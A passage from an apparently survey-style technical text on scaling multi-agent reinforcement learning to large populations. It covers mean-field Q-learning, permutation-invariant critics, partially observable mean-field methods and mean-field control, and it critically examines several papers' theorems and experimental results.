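The game violates the pairwise factorisation because a food location counts once however many agents stand on it. If two agents are one step away from the same free location, the team gains as much when one moves there as when both do, before subtracting the collision penalty. An average of pairwise terms would put the gain from one agent at half the gain from two. As in the Gaussian squeeze, however, a critic that learns from returns does not depend on the factorisation. The missing link between position and action is probably a bigger problem. The fact that 30% of the agents moved left does not show which food locations they were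 heading for.

But a failed approximation cannot explain most of the collapse, because MADDPG does not approximate the joint action and its reward also fell, from 55 with three agents to 10 with 24. In the largest game, MADDPG's agents occupied 2.3 of the 24 locations on average and the mean-field agents 1.8, both far fewer than the 13.6 that EPC's agents occupied. Even MADDPG's lead with three agents may have little to do with finding food. The two methods occupied nearly the same share of locations, 62% and 61%, so the mean-field agents probably scored lower because of collisions.

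The uncompressed observations are the other possible explanation. MADDPG with attention takes the same observations and actions as the original and trained for the same number of episodes, but with 12 agents it scored 49 and the original scored 6. An ordinary network evidently makes poor use of such a long input. This is only indirect evidence about observations, because the attention networks changed both how the critic processes observations and actions and how the policy processes observations.

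How far this explanation reaches depends on what the mean-field critic received as input, and the paper does not specify it. Its introduction describes the method of Yang and colleagues as feeding the critic "the state information" and the average action of nearby agents. The appendices list learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of episodes and the entity types for the attention networks. They do not list the baseline's inputs, its neighbourhood or whether it was MF-Q or MF-AC. There are two likely possibilities:

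- **The joint observation.** With 24 agents in Food Collection, the critic would take 2,266 entries, almost as many as MADDPG's. Similar results would then be no surprise, and any remaining gap would have to come from the mean action or from chance. Long and colleagues trained each method with only three random seeds.
- **The agent's own observation.** The critic would take 104 entries, and because each agent sees everything, it would lose hardly any information about the state. Its failure with 24 agents would then count against the length of the critic's input as the main cause. The policy's 94 entries would remain as a possible cause.

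The curriculum also raised rewards, which neither explanation covers. MADDPG with attention and the version with doubling alone use the same networks and inputs, but with 24 agents in Food Collection the first earned 33 and the second 50, and in the largest battle they earned 29 and 109. The agents trained with doubling started from policies that already worked in a smaller game. Part of the difficulty of a large population is therefore finding good behaviour from scratch, and a shorter input would not necessarily remove that difficulty.

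The experiment does not separate the effect of approximating the actions from the effect of long observations. Separating them would take four critics, trained with the same policy network, that combine either the joint or the mean action with either plain or attention-based processing of the observations. Long and colleagues did not test the mean action with attention over observations. If that critic matched MADDPG with attention in Food Collection, the mean action would not be the cause of the poor results, but if it did no better than the mean-field baseline, their explanation would be right.

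## Critics that ignore the order of the agents

The attention networks of Long and colleagues changed the critic and the policy at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Liu and colleagues changed only the critic, replacing the ordinary one in MADDPG with a permutation invariant critic (PIC). An agent in their games observes only its nearest neighbours, at most five in cooperative navigation, so the policy's input stops growing at 26 numbers. The critic still takes the observations and actions of all N agents.

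An ordinary critic has separate weights for each position in its input, so its output changes with the agents' order. Fifteen agents have 15! possible orders, or about 1.3 × 10^12.

### Shared weights and pooling

PIC starts with one row of numbers per agent, h_i, which contains the agent's observation and action. Each layer then computes a new row for every agent:

h_i′ = σ( h_i W_self + (1/N) Σ_{j≠i} h_j W_other )

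The matrix W_self holds the weights for the agent's own row, and W_other holds the weights for the other agents' rows. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Liu and colleagues call this a graph convolution because it treats the agents as points in a graph and passes information along the links between them. In the standard version, every agent is linked to every other.

Suppose three agents start with the numbers 3, 6 and 9, and both weights are 1. The first agent's new number is 3 + (6 + 9)/3 = 8, and the other two get 10 and 12. If the agents come in a different order, the layer returns the same three numbers, rearranged to match. This property is called permutation equivariance.

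Pooling then removes the order of the agents. After two layers, PIC takes the largest value in each column across all agents, and the largest of 8, 10 and 12 is 12 however they are listed. A final layer turns the pooled row of 128 numbers into one estimate for the whole team, which is enough because the agents share one reward.

The sizes of W_self and W_other depend on the length of one agent's row and not on N. An ordinary critic for 100 agents, each with 26 observation entries and five action entries, needs 100 × 31 × 128 = 396,800 weights in its first layer alone. Liu and colleagues give totals of 413,000 parameters for the ordinary critic and 46,000 for PIC. With eight agents, the totals are 44,000 and 40,000. (The formula gives no reason for PIC's small increase.)

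Treating all agents alike is a mistake when they differ. In heterogeneous navigation, half of the agents are small and fast, half are big and slow, and a collision between the two kinds carries a large penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore add a group attribute to each agent's row. The attribute is two numbers that all members of a group share and that training adjusts along with the weights. Swapping two fast agents still leaves the critic's output unchanged, but swapping a fast agent with a slow one changes it. The multi-type version of MF-Q needs another mean action for each additional type, whereas the attribute can stay at two numbers. However, the user has to know the groups in advance. With 16 agents, PIC scored −1,826 and the ordinary critic −3,410.

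### Cooperative navigation with 3 to 200 agents

Liu and colleagues trained every method for 60,000 episodes with five random seeds. The table gives the average reward over the last 10,000 evaluation episodes. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the game changes with the number of agents.

| Agents | Ordinary critic | Ordinary critic, shuffled data | PIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −363 | −362 | −356 |
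| 6 | −3,943 | −4,025 | −3,383 |
| 15 | −6,490 | −6,280 | −1,999 |
| 30 | −20,722 | −21,205 | −11,363 |
| 100 | −128,100 | −128,024 | −71,495 |
| 200 | −502,349 | −509,963 | −436,215 |

PIC cut the loss by 69% with 15 agents and by about 45% with 30 and 100. The gain was 2% with three agents, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), and 13% with 200, which was only just significant (p = 0.048). Liu and colleagues summarise the gain as 15% to 50% in all tasks, but it was smaller for the smallest teams and much larger in the prey-and-predator game, where 100 predators earned 99,391 with PIC and 19,894 without it.

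Liu and colleagues measured how far each critic's estimates were from its training targets. As they added agents, the ordinary critic's error grew relative to PIC's. Both methods used the same policy network, so this is better evidence that the critic's handling of a long input matters than Long and colleagues' comparison is.

The middle column shows the results of a simpler remedy, shuffling the agents' order in the training data so that an ordinary critic learns to ignore it. Shuffling made little difference at any of the six sizes and lowered the score at three. With 15 agents, 60,000 episodes of at most 50 steps yield no more than three million situations, each of which can be written in 1.3 × 10^12 orders, so the network has to generalise from a tiny fraction of them. In *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bousias, Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues (2025) object more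 generally that data augmentation takes more computing time and does not guarantee generalisation.

Liu and colleagues also tried linking each agent only to its nearest neighbours inside the critic. In cooperative navigation with 15 agents, this lowered the reward only a little: PIC scored −2,162 with two neighbours, −2,059 with six and −1,977 with all. In prey and predator, the corresponding scores were 3,014, 3,163 and 10,239. As in the organization game, leaving out distant agents can lose most of the reward, and the size of the loss depends on the task.

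### Deep Sets and the mean action

PIC belongs to a family of networks that Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, described mathematically. They proved that a function of a set ignores the order of its elements if and only if it has the form

f(X) = ρ( Σ_{x∈X} φ(x) )

The function φ turns each element into a vector, and ρ turns the sum of these vectors into the output. The proof covers elements from a countable collection. For real numbers, Zaheer and colleagues proved the result only for sets of a fixed size, which is enough for a critic with a fixed number of agents.

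They also proved that a standard network layer is equivariant only if it combines each element's own input, with one weight, and the total over all elements, with another. PIC's layer has this form. The sum over the other agents is the total minus the agent's own row, so the layer is the same as

h_i′ = σ( h_i (W_self − W_other/N) + (1/N) (Σ_j h_j) W_other )

In the Deep Sets form, the mean action has a φ that returns only the one-hot action and a ρ that divides by the number of neighbours. Other choices of φ keep more. Take the two opponents of the previous section, one near and one far, where either the near one attacks or the far one does:

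| What φ returns for each agent | What the total contains | Does it separate the two situations? |
|---|---|---|
| Its action | Number of agents taking each action | No |
| Its place and its action, side by side | Number in each place, and number taking each action | No |
| Its combination of place and action | Number in each place taking each action | Yes |
| A learned function of its observation and action | Whatever helps to predict the return | It can |

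The second row shows that a linear φ is not enough, even when it receives both the observation and the action, because the total still contains only separate sums of observations and actions. φ needs a nonlinear step, such as max(0, near + attack − 1), which is 1 for a near attacker and 0 for every other agent. In PIC, the first layer averages the other agents' raw rows, so it loses the link between each agent's position and action. The second layer averages rows that have already passed through σ, so it can keep that link.

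A fixed summary such as the mean action needs no training and has a known meaning, while a learned summary has to be trained from rewards. The extra training is worthwhile when nobody knows beforehand which combinations matter, as in the particle games.

### What a pooled vector can lose

If each agent is in one of ten places and takes one of five actions, 50 counts record how many agents have each combination of place and action. When the agents are exchangeable, these counts keep all the information a critic needs, and there are 50 of them whether there are ten agents or ten thousand.

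In theory, a single entry is enough. Zaheer and colleagues' proof gives each possible element its own digit in one long number. With 100 agents and 50 combinations as the possible elements, each digit has to hold a count from 0 to 100. The number therefore needs about 100 decimal digits of precision, while the 32-bit numbers usually used in neural networks have about seven.

The limit is stricter for continuous inputs, such as positions on a plane. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* that if φ and ρ are continuous, as they are in a neural network, the total needs at least M entries to represent every function of a set of M elements. With fewer entries, it cannot represent some functions, including the maximum. If ρ could always recover the largest element from the total, one could subtract that element's contribution, recover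 the next largest, and continue until all M were known. The total would then encode M independent numbers, but no continuous function can map M independent numbers to fewer than M without giving some different inputs the same output.

The theorem concerns exact representation, and an approximation can need far fewer entries. With φ(x) = exp(50x) and ρ(z) = ln(z)/50, a total with one entry gives the maximum of 100 numbers with an error of at most ln(100)/50, or about 0.09. But this entry provides little other information, so a critic that needs many features of the population needs a wide vector. PIC's 128 columns are fewer than the 200 agents in its largest test. The theorem does not apply directly to PIC, because it also pools inside each layer, but Wagstaff and colleagues prove a similar limit for max pooling.

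The type of pooling also determines what information the critic keeps. An average loses the number of agents, as the mean action does. A maximum does not show whether one agent or ten produced the largest value. A sum keeps both kinds of information but grows with the population, so a network trained on smaller teams may perform poorly on larger ones.

### Policies that ignore the order

The same idea applies to policies whose observations list other agents. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Multiagent State Space* (Hao, Mao and colleagues, 2022) uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. If enemies 1 and 2 swap places in an agent's observation, the values of its movement actions should stay the same, but the values of "attack enemy 1" and "attack enemy 2" should swap too. The network must therefore be invariant for the movement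 outputs and equivariant for the attack outputs.

By one estimate, ignoring the order of m entities shrinks the observation space by a factor of m! in total. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that no two entities are alike. With 100 agents, each in one of 50 categories, dividing by 100! would leave about 10^12 distinct situations, but there are close to 10^40.

Hao and colleagues started their tests from QMIX, which trains a Q-function for each agent and combines these into a team value with a mixing network. Plain Deep Sets and graph networks did worse than unmodified QMIX, and shuffling the data made learning collapse on three of the four maps. Hao and colleagues blame the use of one shared φ for all entities. But their Deep Sets version multiplies every entity's features by a single weight matrix, so its total is a weighted sum of the raw features. Two enemies with health 0.1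 and 0.9 then give the same total as two with health 0.5 each.

Their own method, the hyper policy network (HPN), uses a small network to generate a separate weight matrix for each entity from that entity's features. This is still one function φ applied to every entity, but a far more flexible one. The results therefore count against a weak φ rather than against the Deep Sets form. HPN with QMIX won 100% of test battles on almost all of the hard and super-hard maps. An enlarged QMIX with more parameters than HPN did no better than the original QMIX. When used as the critic in MADDPG, HPN also beat PIC in cooperative navigation with six agents.

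Park, Seong and Ko (2025), in *SPECTra*, replaced HPN's sum with attention. In ordinary self-attention, every entity in an agent's observation attends to every other, so the work grows with n² for n entities. In SPECTra only the agent itself attends to the others, and the work grows with n. They also made QMIX's mixing network independent of the order and number of agents. They tested it on SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft benchmark with random teams and starting positions. The table gives the number of parameters, in thousands, for battles between Terran units:

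| Battle | SPECTra | HPN | UPDeT (self-attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 5 | 73 | 134 | 79 |
| 10 against 10 | 73 | 177 | 122 |
| 20 against 20 | 73 | 293 | 237 |

Most of HPN's growth comes from the mixing network. When HPN is combined with a method that adds up the agents' values, it grows only from 98,000 to 99,000 parameters. SPECTra performed well in battles of 20 against 20, where UPDeT's results dropped sharply. SPECTra's fixed size also allows training to begin with smaller battles, as in Long and colleagues' curriculum. Spending the first 30% of training on battles of 5 against 5 improved the results in larger ones.

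Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, went further by giving the policy every agent's observations. Much like PIC's layer, theirs adds a function of the agent's own row to a function of the average row, and they acknowledge that it cannot approximate every equivariant function. In a warehouse game with four robots, the best policy trained with QPLEX, an existing method, earned 23.2 on average, and the best policy with their network earned 44.6. Going from four to eight agents in cooperative navigation raised the number of parameters from 28,400 to 29,900.

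Ignoring the order is riskier in a policy than in a critic, because an equivariant policy gives two agents with the same input the same action probabilities. In the Gaussian squeeze, MF-Q needed an agent embedding to avoid this. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, trained a transformer policy for cooperative navigation and penalised it for depending on the agents' order. A policy that always gives every agent the same action incurs no such penalty. With three agents and no penalty, reordering the input changed 50% of the chosen actions. A weak penalty reduced this to 20%, but the share of steps on which all three agents chose the same action rose from 19% to 74%.

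With four agents, the same penalty made all agents choose the same action at every step. Thakur and Singhal treat this as a failure, but that run had the highest return of the six settings, −28 compared with −58 without a penalty. They trained each setting only once, so the higher return may be due to chance, but their four-agent results do not show that identical actions reduced the reward. It is safer to build equivariance into the network, as HPN and SPECTra do, and let agents differ through their observations.

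### What still grows with N

None of these methods shortens the raw input. PIC's critic for 200 agents still takes 200 rows of 31 numbers as input. A buffer of one million steps, the size Liu and colleagues used, holds 6.2 billion numbers, or about 25 gigabytes at four bytes each, not counting the next step's observations.

Computation also grows with the number of agents. PIC's layer takes computation proportional to N² when it is written as a product with an N × N matrix of links, but computing the total once and subtracting each agent's own row makes it proportional to N. The team's total computation grows faster when every agent runs its own network over a list of entities. With 20 agents and 40 entities, SPECTra's attention makes 20 × 40 = 800 comparisons per step and self-attention makes 20 × 40² = 32,000. At 5 against 5, the figures are 50 and 500. Although the number of parameters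 stayed constant, Park, Seong and Ko had to cut the batch size from 128 at 5 against 5 to 10 at 20 against 20 to fit the data into memory.

The simulator can also be a bottleneck. Training 30 agents in the original particle games took Liu and colleagues more than 100 hours. After they rewrote the calculation of forces and collisions, the same training took less than five hours, and training 200 agents took less than a day.

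Much larger populations are possible when the equations of the environment are known, which the critics above do not require. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Multi-Agent Deep FBSDEs*, used a model of the dynamics and order-independent features to compute equilibria of an interbank lending game with up to 3,000 agents, compared with 100 in earlier work.

PIC still needs every agent's observation and action during training, so physical robots would have to transmit theirs. Xu and colleagues' policy also needs all the observations after training, so every agent must be able to communicate for as long as the team operates.

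## Agents that see only part of the population

Many agents observe only part of the population, even during training. A car's sensors cover only nearby traffic, and a robot in a swarm detects only its nearest neighbours. Such agents lack both the global state s and the neighbours' mean action, which MF-Q takes as input.

A limited view keeps the input short, as in the battle game, by omitting every agent outside it. Suppose an agent sees seven of 49 others, and about half of the 49 attack. If the seven were a random sample, the share of attackers among them would typically differ from the share among all 49 by about 0.18. But the agent sees the nearest seven, and nearby agents often act alike, so the error can be larger. For example, an agent at the front may see only attackers while most of its army is still marching.

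### Estimating the mean action from the agents in view

*Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adapts MF-Q to agents that see every agent within a fixed radius and none beyond it. Its Q-function is Q_i(o_i, a_i, ã_i), where the agent's own observation o_i replaces the global state and an estimate ã_i replaces the exact mean action. The update rule is otherwise the same as in MF-Q.

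The agent treats the shares of the population that choose each of the L actions as an unknown vector θ = (θ_1, …, θ_L). It describes its uncertainty about θ with a Dirichlet distribution, which gives each possible vector a density proportional to

θ_1^(η_1 − 1) · … · θ_L^(η_L − 1)

The numbers η_k work like counts of actions seen in advance. If they all equal 1, the prior is uniform over the possible vectors. When the agent sees c_k neighbours take action k, it adds c_k to η_k, and the updated distribution is still Dirichlet. The agent then draws samples from this distribution and uses their average as ã_i.

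Suppose there are two actions, and the agent sees three attacks and one move. Under a uniform prior, the parameters become (1 + 3, 1 + 1) = (4, 2), and the expected share of attackers is 4/6 = 0.67, compared with 0.75 among the agents in view:

| Seen | Plain average | Expected share of attackers | Standard deviation of one draw | Standard deviation of an average of 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
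| Nobody | undefined | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.029 |
| 3 attacks, 1 move | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 30 attacks, 10 moves | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

The estimate therefore reflects how many agents are in view, which the plain average does not, and it is defined even when the agent sees no others.

Subramanian and colleagues draw samples instead of using the expected share, to add noise that helps agents explore and escape poor behaviour. But in their experiments each estimate averages 100 draws, which removes nine tenths of that noise. If the method helps, that may be due more to the correction towards the prior than to exploration.

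The strength of that correction depends on the number of actions. The games in the experiments have 21 actions, so a uniform prior counts as much as 21 observed agents. If an agent sees seven neighbours and all of them take the same action, the estimated share is 8/28 = 0.29 instead of 1. The pseudocode sets the parameters once, before training, and updates them at every step. If the counts accumulate over 100 steps with seven neighbours in view, and all seven then suddenly change action, the estimate moves by only about 1%. If each step starts again from the prior, the estimate responds to the neighbours' current actions but stays close to uniform.

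In a second setting, an agent sees another at distance d only with probability e^(−d), which is 37% at a distance of 1 and 5% at a distance of 3. It also estimates how close the others tend to be by fitting a Gamma distribution to the distances of the agents it sees and averaging samples from it. The Q-function takes this estimate as an extra input. Subramanian and colleagues argue that the estimate helps an agent judge how risky an attack is when there may be others it hasn't seen.

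### What the error bound covers

Subramanian and colleagues prove that each entry of the estimate differs from the true mean action by at most

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of draws from the Dirichlet distribution. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 strays from its expected value. The paper gives the probability that the bound holds as at least δ, but Hoeffding's inequality gives 1 − δ. With 100 draws, the difference is at most 0.136 with a probability of 95%.

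The larger problem is that n is the number of draws, not the number of agents in view. The proof assumes that every agent is visible and that there are enough agents for the centre of the Dirichlet distribution to match the true mean action. With three attacks and one move in view, more draws bring the estimated share of attackers closer to 0.67, even if only a tenth of the whole army is attacking. The theorem therefore covers the noise that the algorithm adds on purpose, but not the error caused by the limited view.

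The next step multiplies the difference by the Q-function's sensitivity to the mean action. Here the proof squares the difference without justification, which reduces it from 0.136 to 0.018 and makes the resulting term about seven times too small.

The main theorem bounds the gap between the learned values and those of a Nash equilibrium by 2D, where D = Z + K√2. Z, the term from the previous step, shrinks as n grows. K measures how strongly the Q-function depends on the agent's own action, so K√2 stays the same however many samples the agent draws.

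In the Ising game, this bound is too loose to be informative. An agent whose four neighbours all choose up earns 2 for up and −2 for down, so K√2 is at least 4 and the permitted error 2D is at least 8. But all values in the game lie between −2 and 2, so an estimate in that range is wrong by at most 4. Subramanian and colleagues ran a tabular version with 100 agents. The mean squared error fell and stayed below D/10, and they conclude that a stronger theorem may be possible. The theorem also keeps the demanding condition on stage games from MF-Q's proof, which they list among its "minor assumptions".

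### Battles with six to eight agents in view

The experimental evidence is stronger than the theory. Subramanian and colleagues used three games on the MAgent platform. In Multibattle, two armies of 25 fight each other, and agents see at most six cells away. Battle-Gathering adds food, whose position every agent knows, and in the third game 20 predators hunt 40 faster prey. Agents saw six to eight of the 50 fighters on average, and the networks took in at most the 20 nearest agents. (That average must come from the fixed radius, or from another unit of distance. With a visibility of e^(−d), an agent on a grid with every cell occupied would see only about 5.5 others.)

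The comparison methods were independent Q-learning and versions of MF-Q and MF-AC that average the actions of the agents in view. Each method trained against itself in 20 separate runs, and then the trained groups fought each other in sets of 1,000 games. The table gives the p-values for the lead of the Dirichlet method over the next best one:

| Game | Training, fixed radius | Training, visibility by distance | Test games |
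|---|---|---|---|
| Multibattle | < 0.03 | < 0.03 | < 0.01 |
| Battle-Gathering | < 0.01 | < 0.02 | < 0.01 |
| Predators and prey | < 0.1 | < 0.4 | < 0.01 |

In Multibattle, the Dirichlet method won more than half of its test games against every opponent. Its lead was smaller in the other two games. Subramanian and colleagues explain that agents in those games can work out much of what they need to do from visible food and fixed roles, so an estimate of the others' behaviour adds less. When visibility depended on distance, the version with the extra input beat the one without it (p < 0.02). Plain averaging over the agents in view sometimes did worse than independent Q-learning, which ignores the others' actions, so using a poor estimate of the mean action can be worse than using no estimate.

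Agents with a limited view are usually given memory, but versions of MF-Q and independent Q-learning with a recurrent layer also lost. In Multibattle they settled early on poor behaviour. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the recurrent layer overloads agents with information. Recurrent networks may instead need different settings, since these were trained with almost the same ones as the other methods.

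Subramanian and colleagues also tested how the limited view itself affects rewards by training their method in Multibattle with viewing distances of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 cells. Rewards rose with distance but were almost the same at 8 and 10. Unlike in the organization game, agents far away have little effect on what a fighter should do next, because it can attack only the eight cells around it.

### Choosing which neighbours to count

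Yang, Liu and Zhou (2023), in *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention*, object that the Dirichlet step treats agents as independent and ignores their features. In their example, most of the comrades around an agent move down, and the Dirichlet estimate is 0.42 for down, 0.31 for up, 0.14 for left and 0.13 for right. The agent's best move, however, is up, because that would help to encircle the enemy.

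The example conflates estimating what the neighbours do, which is the Dirichlet distribution's role, with choosing the agent's own action, which is the Q-function's. A Q-function could therefore learn to go up when most comrades go down. The objection to ignoring features is still sound, because counts do not record where each neighbour stands. The same information is lost in the earlier example with one opponent nearby and another out of reach.

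GAMFQ compares the agent's features with those of each visible neighbour, uses attention to produce a graph of the neighbours that matter, and averages only their actions. If the method learned to drop the opponent out of reach, the mean action would be (1, 0) when the near opponent attacks and (0, 1) when it waits. The plain average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. In three MAgent tasks, GAMFQ outperformed two baselines and the earlier partially observable mean-field methods. It still learns nothing about agents outside the view, because it can only select among visible neighbours.

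### Estimating where the others are

An agent can also estimate the population distribution, the share of agents in each state. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) does this for two teams on a battlefield. Each agent collects counts of the opponents that it and its communication partners can see, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the states that neither it nor its partners can see.

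Suppose an agent knows that 60 of its 100 opponents are in four of ten places. It assigns the other 40 evenly to the remaining six places, about 6.7 to each. If all 40 are really in one place, its estimate puts a third of the opponents in the wrong place. This fraction is the total variation distance, which the paper uses to measure the error. Training uses the true distribution and includes a penalty that keeps the policy from reacting strongly to small changes in it, so small errors in the estimate lead to small changes in behaviour.

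Even the exact population distribution does not always give an agent enough information to predict what happens next. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, study games with finitely many players and four levels of information: the global state, the agent's own state with the population distribution, its own state with a compressed version of the distribution, and its own state alone. They prove that an agent that sees its own state and the distribution faces a fully observed decision problem if the other agents all follow the same fixed policy. This is not true in general if their policies differ. Suppose one agent always stays where it is and another always moves. The distribution can show that one of them is at a certain place without showing which one, so an agent that sees only the distribution and its own state can't predict whether the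 agent there will stay.

Yongacoglu and colleagues also show that, under fixed policies, agents that estimate values with a single-agent method reach stable estimates at all four levels. They call these values subjective because the agent wrongly treats its problem as fully observed. Stable estimates therefore don't show that an agent sees enough of the population.

### Populations that develop predictably

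An agent need not observe the distribution if it can work it out in advance. Cui, Hauck and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior*, use this idea for cooperative agents. Each agent has a hidden individual state, receives an observation that depends on this state and on the population distribution, and chooses an action from the observation alone. All agents follow the same policy and have no memory. Cui and colleagues simplify the problem in three steps:

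1. They let the number of agents go to infinity. The random differences between individuals then average out, and the present distribution and the policy determine the next distribution exactly.
2. They let the policy take the distribution as an input. This gives no advantage in the infinite population, because the whole sequence of distributions follows from the first one.
3. They treat the population as a single decision maker. Its state is the distribution, and its action is a rule that maps every possible observation to action probabilities.

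In training, a network takes the current distribution of N simulated agents and outputs the parameters of one rule, which every agent applies to its own observation. The network receives the distribution as a smoothed density at a fixed number of points, so the input size does not grow with N. After training, the agents follow the rules that the network outputs for the predicted sequence of distributions, so each agent needs only its own observation and the time.

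The network must not choose at random between rules. Suppose the agents should all gather at one of two places. If the network picks one place at random for everybody, they gather there, but if each agent makes its own random pick, the group splits. Individual agents may still need to act at random, for example to spread out evenly.

Cui and colleagues prove that the gap to the best policy vanishes as N grows. For finite sets of states and actions, the approximation error behind this result shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The proof requires the dynamics, observations and rewards to change continuously with the distribution. If the rules switch when half of the agents are in one place, a finite population fluctuates across the threshold while the infinite one stays on it. The result also holds only in comparison with policies that have no memory and observe equally little.

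The experiments used 200 agents. In one task the agents gather while observing their own positions with noise, and in others they align their headings or rhythms with neighbours while seeing only relative directions. Alignment, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), exceeded 0.9 on all four surfaces tested and came close to 0.99 on a torus. Removing the distribution after training made little difference. Rewards were usually similar to those of MAPPO, which uses a centralised critic, and IPPO, in which each agent learns alone. Since IPPO does as well without the distribution, these tasks give little evidence that the distribution helps in training. The method's advantage is that its learning problem does not grow with N and has a guarantee.

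*Collaborative Optimization of the Age of Information under Partial Observability* (Tahir, Cui and colleagues, 2023) adds memory to this framework. Its agents are sensors that send updates through a shared channel, which drops messages when it is full, and they aim to keep the receiver's information as fresh as possible. A sensor learns how old its latest update is only from acknowledgements, which arrive late and out of order, so it keeps a set of guesses about the age, called a particle filter. When an acknowledgement arrives, the sensor resets all guesses to the reported age at the reported time and simulates forward to the present. This memory covers only the sensor's own state, so its size does not depend on the number of sensors. The sensors do not estimate how busy the channel is between their own messages, because that would require knowing what the others did.

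### Shared shocks and shared memory

The prediction fails when a random shock affects everyone at once. If the shock can take two values at each step, there are about a million possible sequences of distributions after 20 steps, and an agent has to infer which one it is in. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for agents that each pursue their own reward, such as investors.

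If agents remember everything they have seen and done, training has to track the share of the population with each possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with time. Wibault and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all agents receive the same observation of the population and the shock, such as a price or a reported infection rate. Each agent's policy takes as input the agent's current state and a recurrent network's summary of past shared observations. Since this summary is the same for every agent, training has to track only the share of the population in each state.

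The restriction does no harm if an agent's private past reveals nothing more about the population. For example, an investor who knows the price history and the current value of their portfolio learns little more about the economy from their own past trades. Wibault and colleagues acknowledge that this condition does not always hold and give a counterexample.

Training also relies on knowing how an individual's state changes in response to its actions. The algorithm averages exactly over individual outcomes and samples only the shared shocks, which reduces noise in the learning signal. It converged about ten times faster than model-free reinforcement learning and as fast as earlier methods of its kind that have no memory. Once trained, the agents need neither the model nor the population distribution, but the faster training is possible only where someone can write the model down.

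### The cost of using only local information

How much would agents gain if they could see everything? Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare policies that each agent can execute locally with the best policy of any kind, including those that use information from all agents. They prove that some local policy comes within an error of order

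(√|X| + √|U|) / √N

where |X| and |U| are the numbers of individual states and actions. The result holds for cooperative agents and a sufficiently small discount factor, so rewards far in the future must count for little. With ten states and five actions, the expression is 0.54 for 100 agents and 0.054 for 10,000. Only the ratio is informative, because the formula leaves out a constant factor.

The organization game helps show where such a loss comes from. Suppose 100 workers each choose between group and self at random, without seeing the others' choices, and the organization needs a group majority. If each worker chose group with probability 0.5, the majority would fail about half of the time. To reach a majority about 97% of the time, each worker has to choose group with probability 0.6, so about ten more workers than necessary give up the higher reward for self. With 10,000 workers, a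 probability of 0.51 is enough. The safety margin shrinks from 10% of the workforce to 1%, in line with 1/√N.

Mondal and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs a local policy from a number of samples proportional to 1/ε³, so halving the target error ε takes eight times as many samples. The policy's distance from the optimum is on the order of ε or the expression above, whichever is larger. Once ε is smaller than that expression, only a larger population improves the guarantee.

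A larger population helps by averaging out independent random choices, but it does not average out shocks that all agents share. If one of two roads closes at random each day and drivers cannot find out which, on average half of them choose the wrong road, whether there are 100 drivers or a million.

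## The population distribution as the input

Mean-field Q-learning compresses the joint action but not the global state s. The population distribution can replace s if the agents are exchangeable and the distribution is known. If each agent is in one of ten places, the distribution is ten numbers, whether there are 100 agents or a million.

### Mean-field control and mean-field games

Two theories describe infinite populations by their distribution. In mean-field control, agents cooperate, and a planner picks one policy for all of them to maximize the average reward, accounting for how that policy changes the distribution. In a mean-field game, each agent pursues its own reward and is too small to shift the distribution, so it takes the distribution at each time step as given and chooses a best reply. An equilibrium is a policy that is a best reply to the distributions that arise when everyone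 follows it.

The game and the planner's problem can lead to different behaviour. Suppose drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow one that takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it. In the game, everyone takes the narrow road, because it is never slower, and the trip takes 60 minutes. The planner sends half of the drivers down each road, so the narrow road takes 30 minutes and the average trip takes 45. Each driver on the wide road would gain by switching, so the planner's solution is not an equilibrium.

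*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph that Carmona and Laurière developed from lecture notes in 2026, focuses on control. Its central point is that the probability distribution becomes the state of the decision problem, so the mean field does more than shorten the input. According to the monograph, mean-field models need a homogeneous population, whereas methods that use a sparse network of interactions can track individual agents and let them differ.

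### A Q-function for the whole population

In mean-field control, the Q-function takes two inputs. One is the distribution μ, and the other is a rule h that gives the action probabilities for an agent in each state. The Q-function satisfies

Q(μ, h) = r(μ, h) + γ max_h′ Q(μ′, h′)

where r(μ, h) is the average reward across the population, and μ′ is the next distribution:

μ′(y) = Σ_x μ(x) Σ_a h(a | x) P(y | x, a, μ)

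Here P is the probability that an agent in state x moves to state y after taking action a. Researchers call this a lifted Q-function because it raises the problem from single agents to distributions, and the number of agents, N, does not appear in it.

Suppose 80% of the agents are at place A and 20% at place B. At each step the team's reward is four times the product of the two shares, minus 0.5 times the share of agents that move. An even split with no one moving gives a reward of 1. If agents at A move with probability 0.375 and agents at B stay, 30% of the population moves, the reward is 0.64 − 0.15 = 0.49, and the next distribution is an even split. The team can then stay put and get a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 if γ = 0.9. The value of this rule is 0.49 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.49. If everyone stays for one step and the team applies the rule at the next, the value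 is only about 9.18.

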